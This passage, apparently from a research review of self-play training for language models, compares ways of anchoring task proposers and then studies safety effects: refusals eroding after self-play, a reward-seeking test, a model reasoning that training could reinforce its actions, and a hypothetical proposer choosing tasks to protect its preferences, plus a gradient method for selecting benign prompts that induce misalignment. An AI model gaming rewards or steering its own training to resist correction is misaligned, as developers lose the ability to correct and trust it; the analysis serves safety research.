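|---|---|---|
| General reasoning only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Documents need no human-written questions, but SPICE makes up to 1,024 attempts per document to get a usable question. It counts a question as usable if the system can read the question and its answer, which is the only requirement, so the proposer can still misread the passage or write a question that makes no sense without it. The form of the difficulty reward mattered about as much as the documents did. Replacing SPICE's reward with Absolute Zero's lowered the average score from 44.9 to 40.7.

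*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the answer instead. Designers supply a list of answers, and the proposer searches the web for facts to build a hard question with one of those answers. To check the question, the solver first tries to answer it using the pages the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones. If the solver fails, the system discards the question. This ties each task to a chosen answer and to evidence, but the proposer still decides which facts the solver must find.

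### Unsolved problems as distant targets

Designers can also choose problems they want the model to solve and have the proposer write easier versions. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) did this for programming. It selected 146 "goalposts" from 601 problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. A problem qualified only if Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed it in all of 100 attempts, and also failed it at every checkpoint of three ordinary reinforcement learning runs and after Absolute Zero training.

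Each round of GASP has three steps:

1. The proposer reads a goalpost and writes an easier variant, the "lemma", which the solver must pass in 30 to 70 percent of attempts.
2. The proposer reads only the lemma and writes a harder variant, the "lift", with a target range of 10 to 50 percent.
3. The solver trains on both.

Jana and colleagues hide the goalpost in the second step so that the proposer builds on what the solver can already do instead of copying the goalpost's surface features. They also reject tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

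| Training method | At least one of 20 attempts correct |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 31.2% |
| Ordinary training on LiveCodeBench problems | 33.1% |
| GASP | 33.7% |
| GASP and ordinary training together | 34.5% |

The test has 216 problems, so GASP's lead over ordinary training is about one problem and its lead over Absolute Zero is five or six. Jana and colleagues used the test to choose the best checkpoint from each of their own runs, but used a single published checkpoint for Absolute Zero. This probably favoured GASP over Absolute Zero.

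Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once in 100 attempts, but it often lost a solution by the next checkpoint. The other methods score zero only because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem those methods solved. A fresh run of ordinary training might also solve a few by luck. A variant with a single step of medium-difficulty tasks also solved 11 goalposts, while a variant with only hard tasks solved two. Intermediate tasks therefore seem to help, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer two steps to one for solving the goalposts.

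GASP does not check that a lemma leads towards its goalpost. One goalpost is to count the strings that can be made from a limited supply of each letter. The lemma removes the limits, and the lift then requires palindromes, which has little to do with the original difficulty. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that the model often reuses a problem's story but not its underlying idea, and makes tasks harder by piling on constraints. Writing enough acceptable tasks was also expensive, so they stopped after about 50 rounds, while scores were still rising.

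### Paying for measured progress

SOAR rewards the proposer only if its tasks help the solver with the target problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, started with mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The proposer never sees them. It writes batches of 64 questions with answers, and a copy of the solver trains on each batch for ten steps. The reward for the whole batch is

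accuracy on target problems after training − accuracy before training

The solver then returns to its earlier weights. When the average reward over recent rounds exceeds one percentage point, the best of the trained copies becomes the new starting point, so the proposer has to find tasks that help a stronger solver.

On hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, this method quadrupled the success rate for a single attempt and doubled the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. The starting rates were very low, because Sundaram and colleagues had selected problems that the model never solved. The generated questions also helped on a dataset not used in the reward, and the method avoided the loss of variety that the researchers saw with rewards based on difficulty.

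The proposer's questions could help even when most of its answers were wrong. Well-posed questions mattered more than correct answers. This fits the R-Zero experiments in which invalid questions removed nearly all the benefit of training, but wrong answers can still do harm in longer loops. SOAR discards a batch that makes the solver worse, whereas R-Zero trains on its wrong answers and carries the damage into the next round.

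The direct measurement is noisy and takes a lot of compute. Accuracy on 64 target problems changes in steps of 1.6 points, so Sundaram and colleagues repeat the training on each batch and average the results. All 64 questions in a batch also get the same reward, however much they differ in quality.

### CompassPlay's estimate of progress

The September 2026 paper *CompassPlay* replaces SOAR's trial training with a calculation. It uses gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss, a measure of its error. Let L be the loss on a set of reference problems with known solutions, θ the solver's weights, and g the gradient of the loss on a new task. One small training step of size η on the new task would improve the reference loss by

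L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

For a small enough step, the loss changes in proportion to its slope. If g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss, then

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · g_ref)

The improvement is therefore about η(g · g_ref), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This quantity is also large when g is merely long, so a proposer could raise it by writing tasks that produce large gradients. CompassPlay divides by the two lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

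reward = (g · g_ref) ÷ (length of g × length of g_ref)

A model with only two weights shows the difference. Suppose g_ref is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| New task | g | g · g_ref | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradient in the same direction | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Large gradient, partly in the same direction | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated skill | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite effect | (−3, −4) | −25 | −1.0 |

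Two tasks that the solver passes four times out of eight each can now earn different rewards. Solve rate still filters tasks, because only those with both passes and failures receive the gradient reward. In one run of each version, the cosine led to scores 2.3 points higher in programming and 3.0 points higher in mathematics than the unnormalized dot product.

The calculation estimates progress under simplifying assumptions. It considers a single tiny step and measures how well the solver predicts the text of known solutions, but the solver learns by reinforcement learning and the benchmarks count correct answers.

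When the researchers tested this reward in Absolute Zero's loop, they used 32 MATH problems as the reference set and showed them to neither the proposer nor the solver. The solver still trained only on tasks about short Python programs.

| Proposer's training | Runs | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None, only the solver trains | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
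| Difficulty reward | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gradient reward | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The gradient reward scored higher on all eight individual benchmarks. Its 1.5-point advantage in programming is more reliable than its 2.7-point advantage in mathematics, where scores varied between gradient-reward runs by about as much as they differed between the two rewards. With only three runs, there is a real possibility that these differences are due to chance.

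The difficulty reward produced no gain in mathematics, which suggests that a proposer can learn to write harder tasks without writing ones that help more with the subject. The untrained proposer also did best on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the reference problems, scoring 66.1 against 63.3 for the gradient reward. If the anchor worked simply by steering training towards problems like the 32 reference problems, its advantage should have been clearest on MATH500.

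Computing the gradients makes each step about a third slower. When each method gets 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward's lead over the difficulty reward shrinks to 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. The gradient reward needed much less compute than SOAR, which the researchers rebuilt for the same task. Twenty steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for 200 steps of CompassPlay, because each SOAR step included 16 short training runs. SOAR's scores ended below the starting model's, but this was one short run of an altered version, so it is better evidence about SOAR's compute use than about its quality.

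### A proposer that copied its reference

In their experiment on Bailey and colleagues' theorems, the researchers had no outside proofs to use as a reference set, so they took the reference gradient from the solver's own proof of the theorem in the proposer's prompt.

No task matches a reference gradient better than the reference theorem itself, and here the proposer could see that theorem. By round 75, 96 percent of the tasks eligible for the reward were near-copies. In a check at round 39, 77.5 percent were identical to the original except for names and spacing. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1 percent by round 40.

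The remedy was to reward novelty as well:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. If they share 18 out of 20, the new theorem keeps a tenth of its cosine reward, and an exact copy gets none. The proportion of near-copies then stayed below 0.5 percent from round 60 onwards. J compares only wording, as R-Zero's repetition penalty does, so the same theorem written very differently could still pass.

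| Reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Average lead over the difficulty reward, in theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Copying barely affected the number of proofs, probably because the solver also kept attempting every unproved target. In a loop without fixed targets, the solver would have little to learn from except the copies. With the novelty term, the system took 93 rounds to reach the number of proofs that the difficulty reward produced in 150, and it used 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. Its lead after 150 rounds was small.

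The next table compares how the anchors reach the proposer.

| System | What ties the proposer to a target | Can the proposer see it? | Does its reward depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | Human-approved questions | Yes | No |
| SPICE | Documents | Yes | Only through the answers |
| GASP | Unsolved problems | In the first step | No |
| SOAR | Unsolved problems | No | Yes |
| CompassPlay, programming | 32 solved problems | No | Yes |
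| CompassPlay, theorems | The solver's own proofs | It sees the theorem | Yes |

Only the last system both showed the proposer a reference task and rewarded it for writing tasks with a similar effect on the solver. *CompassPlay* concludes that designers must decide jointly whether to show the reference and how to reward the proposer. Hiding the reference is the simpler protection, since a novelty term needs a good definition of novelty.

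### How tight the anchor should be, and who chooses it

An anchor can also exclude useful tasks that nobody thought to ask for. CompassPlay's reward covers the effect of a single small step, so a task that teaches a skill needed only later may earn no reward. SOAR's reward covers ten steps, which is still a short time to learn a new branch of mathematics. R-Few leaves some room for discovery by sometimes giving the proposer no examples.

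In *CompassPlay*'s results, unanchored practice, with an untrained proposer and no reference set, produced about three-quarters of the full gain in mathematics.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* argues against human-made training data altogether, on the grounds that it limits a model to the ability of the people or models that produced it. Its system, OPT-Zero, uses no outside problems. Its designers still decide what makes an optimisation problem worthwhile, but they do so through the reward formula instead of the data. The formula scores features such as how many variables a problem uses and how closely its constraints are linked.

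The objection applies less to SOAR and GASP, whose targets lie beyond what the model can do. But their targets stay fixed, which limits both methods. Jana and colleagues leave open what should replace a goalpost once the model solves it.

The designers' choice of anchor determines which skills improve. In SPICE, choosing mathematics documents over general ones raised the mathematics average by 9 points and lowered the general average by 7, and no technical test can determine which result is better. A hidden reference set makes this choice harder to see. Someone who inspected CompassPlay's training tasks would find only programs, although 32 mathematics problems had shaped them. Developers could publish the reference set and keep a second set out of the reward to check whether progress extends beyond the first.

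How the designers select the problems matters as much as the subject. SOAR and GASP use only problems that the model fails. In the scheduling example, a solver that always answers A fails only when the user meant B, so a reference set of its failures would contain only those requests. Teaching the solver to always answer B would then raise its measured accuracy from 0 to 100 percent while its accuracy in real use fell from 80 to 20 percent. If the reference set were instead drawn from all real requests, including those the solver already gets right, measured accuracy would fall by the same 60 points. CompassPlay avoids this bias because its 32 problems were not filtered by difficulty, but they came from a mathematics collection rather than a sample of user requests.

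## Changes in values and safety behaviour during self-generated training

An anchor influences which skills a model practises, but training can also change behaviour that none of the tasks involve, such as refusing to help with a crime. People have claimed that practising self-made tasks weakens earlier safety training as a side effect, that the training loop itself rewards harmful habits, and, most worryingly, that a model might deliberately choose tasks that protect its own preferences. Several experiments have measured the side effect, but there is much less evidence for the other two claims.

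### Refusals before and after self-play

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared four models from Absolute Zero with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Automated judges counted the safe responses to harmful requests from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000). The score on RedCode-Gen is the share of its 160 requests for malicious software that the model refused. The table gives percentages before and after self-play.

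| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drops on HarmBench could be chance, because its scores have a standard error of about 2.4 points, but SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance for its drops. The biggest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller Coder model refused 50 requests before training and one afterwards. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

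They found a similar decline in SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising increasingly hard tasks from a curriculum generator. The share of test cases in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. The original agent avoided phishing websites and refused some harmful instructions that the trained agent carried out.

These figures don't quite show a loss of safety training. Absolute Zero's starting models were not the versions tuned as chat assistants, and about a third of their HarmBench responses were already unsafe. HEx-PHI also counts a response as safe unless it fully carries out the harmful request, so a model can score as less safe just by becoming more competent.

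In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) ran Absolute Zero and another self-training method, EVOL-RL, on three small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families that had already been through safety training. The models initially refused 96 to 99 percent of 520 harmful requests. After 500 steps they refused about 70 to 75 percent, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

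*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another replication, found mixed results. The average success rate of harmful requests rose in three of four Absolute Zero models, by between 2 and 8.5 points, and fell slightly in the fourth. In two R-Zero models it fell, from 20.1 to 16.0 percent and from 19.2 to 12.8 percent. R-Zero's models therefore became safer on this measure, although Shi and colleagues describe both systems as becoming less safe. R-Zero has a KL penalty, which Absolute Zero lacks, and its runs lasted only 60 steps. Its models also started without instruction tuning, so they had less safety training to lose. Any of these differences could explain R-Zero's result.

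### Ordinary training on harmless data

Self-play may not have caused the decline. Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions that Absolute Zero generated and found only harmless programming exercises. They then fine-tuned the original 7B Coder model on the correctly solved tasks, using ordinary imitation learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, compared with 63.5 percent after self-play.

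So training on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour even without a proposer, and in this case imitation weakened it more than reinforcement learning did. Shao and colleagues connect the result with earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning chat models on benign data weakened their refusals. One explanation is that safety training changes a model only superficially, so later training for another purpose easily overwrites it.

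The comparison varied only the learning method, so it doesn't show whether self-made tasks add any risk. Testing that would require using the same method on different tasks, for example by running reinforcement learning for the same number of steps on programming problems that people wrote. If refusals fell equally far, the risk would come from specialised training in general.

Even training a model on its own safe answers can make it stop refusing harmful requests. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a method in which a model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt followed by a cue, such as the word "Excellent", and writes an answer. The student learns to give the same answer without the cue, then becomes the next teacher. The prompts were 20 harmful requests that the original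 models had answered safely.

With this cue, Qwen3-14B's rate of compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31 to 97 percent. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size, it rose from 26 to 94 percent. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no such increase. These figures come from the stage of training when the models were least safe, so they don't show where a typical run ends. The experiment also had no proposer.

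### Does the loop reward bad habits?

Safety training can wear away even if nothing in the loop favours harmful behaviour. A stronger claim is that the loop rewards some harmful habits, possibly including always answering. Absolute Zero's solver gets −1 for a response in the wrong format, which would include a refusal, and no task in the loop calls for refusing. This is consistent with refusals nearly disappearing on RedCode-Gen, whose requests look most like the training tasks. But the imitation data contained no refusals either, so this explanation doesn't depend on self-play.

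While training Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues also noticed alarming reasoning in the model's output. In a much-quoted passage, the model proposed a ludicrously convoluted Python function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and took it as a sign that such systems still need oversight.

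Part of the passage describes what the proposer's reward encourages, since a program earns more reward when the solver usually fails to predict its output. The reward doesn't depend on the contempt for humans, but training could still have strengthened it, because an update makes the whole completion more likely, including any reasoning that didn't contribute to the reward.

A single trace shows that the model can produce such text during self-play, but not how common the text was, whether it affected the program, or whether training made it more frequent. The starting Llama model might have written the same thing, since stories about machines outwitting people are common in the text models learn from. To measure frequency, researchers could give the starting model and later checkpoints the same prompts thousands of times and count similar passages. To test whether the passage affected the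 program, they could remove it from the reasoning and see whether the model still writes the same kind of program.

Shi and colleagues provide some broader evidence about habits, using a test based on work by Shao and colleagues. In the test, a model sees records of past actions and their ratings, then has to handle a new case. For example, a customer-service agent might see that refunds always got high ratings, then meet a customer who only wants to know the exchange policy. A model that offers this customer a refund is seeking a high rating at the company's expense.

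Resistance to this temptation fell in five of the six models. In the two R-Zero models it fell from 56.1 to 29.3 percent and from 61.0 to 34.1 percent. The test seems to have only 41 cases, since all the scores are multiples of 1/41. Some of the smaller drops are only two or three cases, but the R-Zero drops are 11 each, which is harder to dismiss. Self-play may have made these models more likely to chase a score, or just better at continuing a pattern in their prompt.

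OpenAI describes how attention to reward can lead to unsafe behaviour. Late in reinforcement learning for capabilities, some of its models reasoned at length about how a task would be graded. A model could correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that following every instruction would earn the reward. These models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, not on tasks they generated themselves.

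None of this shows that a proposer that learns to exploit its reward, for example by writing long theorems joined by "or", goes on to misbehave elsewhere. The misbehaviour may spread, since Shao and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned to write insecure code became misaligned in other areas too. A direct test would train one loop with a guiding model that blocks the exploit and another without it, then compare the resulting models for dishonesty or sabotage on tasks outside the loop.

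### Choosing tasks to protect a preference

A model that deliberately steered its training would have to consider how its present actions affect its later weights. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training.

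GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model could behave well in training to avoid being changed and then act differently after release. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of the kind of reasoning about rewards that OpenAI saw.

GLM-5.3 was responding to standard behavioural tests, not working in a proposer–solver loop, so the finding does not show that a model would write training tasks with the same purpose.

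A model trying to preserve its preferences during training would have more influence if it also proposed the tasks than if it only answered them. Suppose a model prefers long explanations. When a task calls for a short answer, the model as solver must write one or lose reward, and either way training makes short answers more likely. As a proposer rewarded for difficulty, it could avoid setting such tasks. Many other tasks have the same solve rate and earn the same reward, so it could do this without losing reward, and no task would train the preference away.

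The proposer's choices also affect more than a single answer. The solver attempts each task several times, and Absolute Zero keeps valid tasks as examples for later proposals. Developers can also reuse the tasks to train other models. Fan and colleagues, for example, used a 4B model's questions to improve an 8B model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues more generally that the behaviour of current models may carry over to future ones by default.

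Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed how much task selection can matter. When they repeated their self-distillation experiment with harmless prompts chosen at random, the models did not become misaligned. They then selected harmless prompts in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient that would make the model favour unsafe answers over safe ones on a set of harmful requests.
2. Work out how training on each harmless prompt would change the weights.
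3. Score each prompt by the dot product of its change and the gradient, much as in CompassPlay's reward.
4. Train on the prompts with the highest scores, then repeat the selection with the updated model.

Training on the selected prompts raised compliance with harmful requests from 31 to as much as 83 percent in Qwen3-14B and from 26 to 70 percent in Phi-4. On a second benchmark, which scores how harmful the answers are, the averages reached only 24 and 21 percent. The models refused far less often, but many of their answers would probably have been of little use to someone trying to cause harm.

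None of the selected prompts would have looked harmful on its own, so a data gate that checks each task separately could miss this kind of steering. But the researchers had access to the weights and to example answers from an already misaligned model. A proposer would have to predict the effects of its tasks without either. It would also have less freedom if its reward depended on progress towards an outside target, because equally difficult tasks would no longer earn the same reward.

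To test for deliberate steering, researchers could take a model with a known preference and tell it in some runs that its tasks will train its own next version, and in others that they will train an unrelated model. If the model avoided tasks that threaten the preference only when it expected to be trained on them, that would be evidence of steering. Højmark and Newman recommend looking for reasoning about updates throughout training, not only in the final model, because such reasoning is most concerning while the model is still being trained.

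### Safeguards against lost refusals

Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety after self-play by training the 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its HarmBench score had fallen from 64.0 to 59.5 percent during self-play, and this training raised it to 62.75 percent. The gain is 13 more safe responses out of 400, too few to tell whether the recovery was negligible, complete or somewhere in between.

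Mixing in other data during training has drawbacks too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that adding random harmless prompts to the harmful ones did not prevent misalignment. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on agents that learn from stored memory, in which adding refusal examples slowed the loss of safety but made the agents refuse harmless requests. Attack-and-defence self-play, as in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), instead includes safety in the training reward.

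Liu, Fu and Ho tried to protect the part of the model responsible for refusals. They used an interpretability tool to break the model's internal activity into features, and identified the less than 2 percent that contribute most to refusing harmful requests. A penalty during self-play then kept these features close to their original values. This preserved refusals better than adding a safety score to the reward, with little loss of capability. The method depends on having found the right features, since the others can still change and could also affect refusals.

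In *ANCHOR*, a separate 30-billion-parameter model reviewed every training step, including the tasks, the solver's reasoning and the results. It summarised any problems it detected, and the system added the summary to the prompts for the next step. Shi and colleagues compared this with a fixed prompt containing similar guidance. The table averages their results over the four Absolute Zero models and the two R-Zero models.

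| | Before training | Self-play alone | With fixed prompt | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful harmful requests, Absolute Zero | 17% | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| Successful harmful requests, R-Zero | 20% | 14% | 13% | 9% |
| Resistance to chasing ratings, Absolute Zero | 60% | 54% | 56% | 59% |
| Resistance to chasing ratings, R-Zero | 59% | 32% | 41% | 63% |

The reviewer did better than the fixed prompt on every row and brought resistance back to about its original level, but it protected some models less than others. The smallest Absolute Zero model still complied with 22.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 15.6 percent before training.

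Shao and colleagues also recommend testing each updated model for safety before using it and keeping earlier versions to return to, but they did not test this approach. In Liu, Fu and Ho's runs, refusals fell by about 25 points in 500 steps, or half a point every ten steps. A test with 520 requests can't reliably detect a change that small, so a developer who checked every ten steps and compared each version only with the previous one could approve every update and miss most of the decline. Comparing each version with the original model would reveal it.
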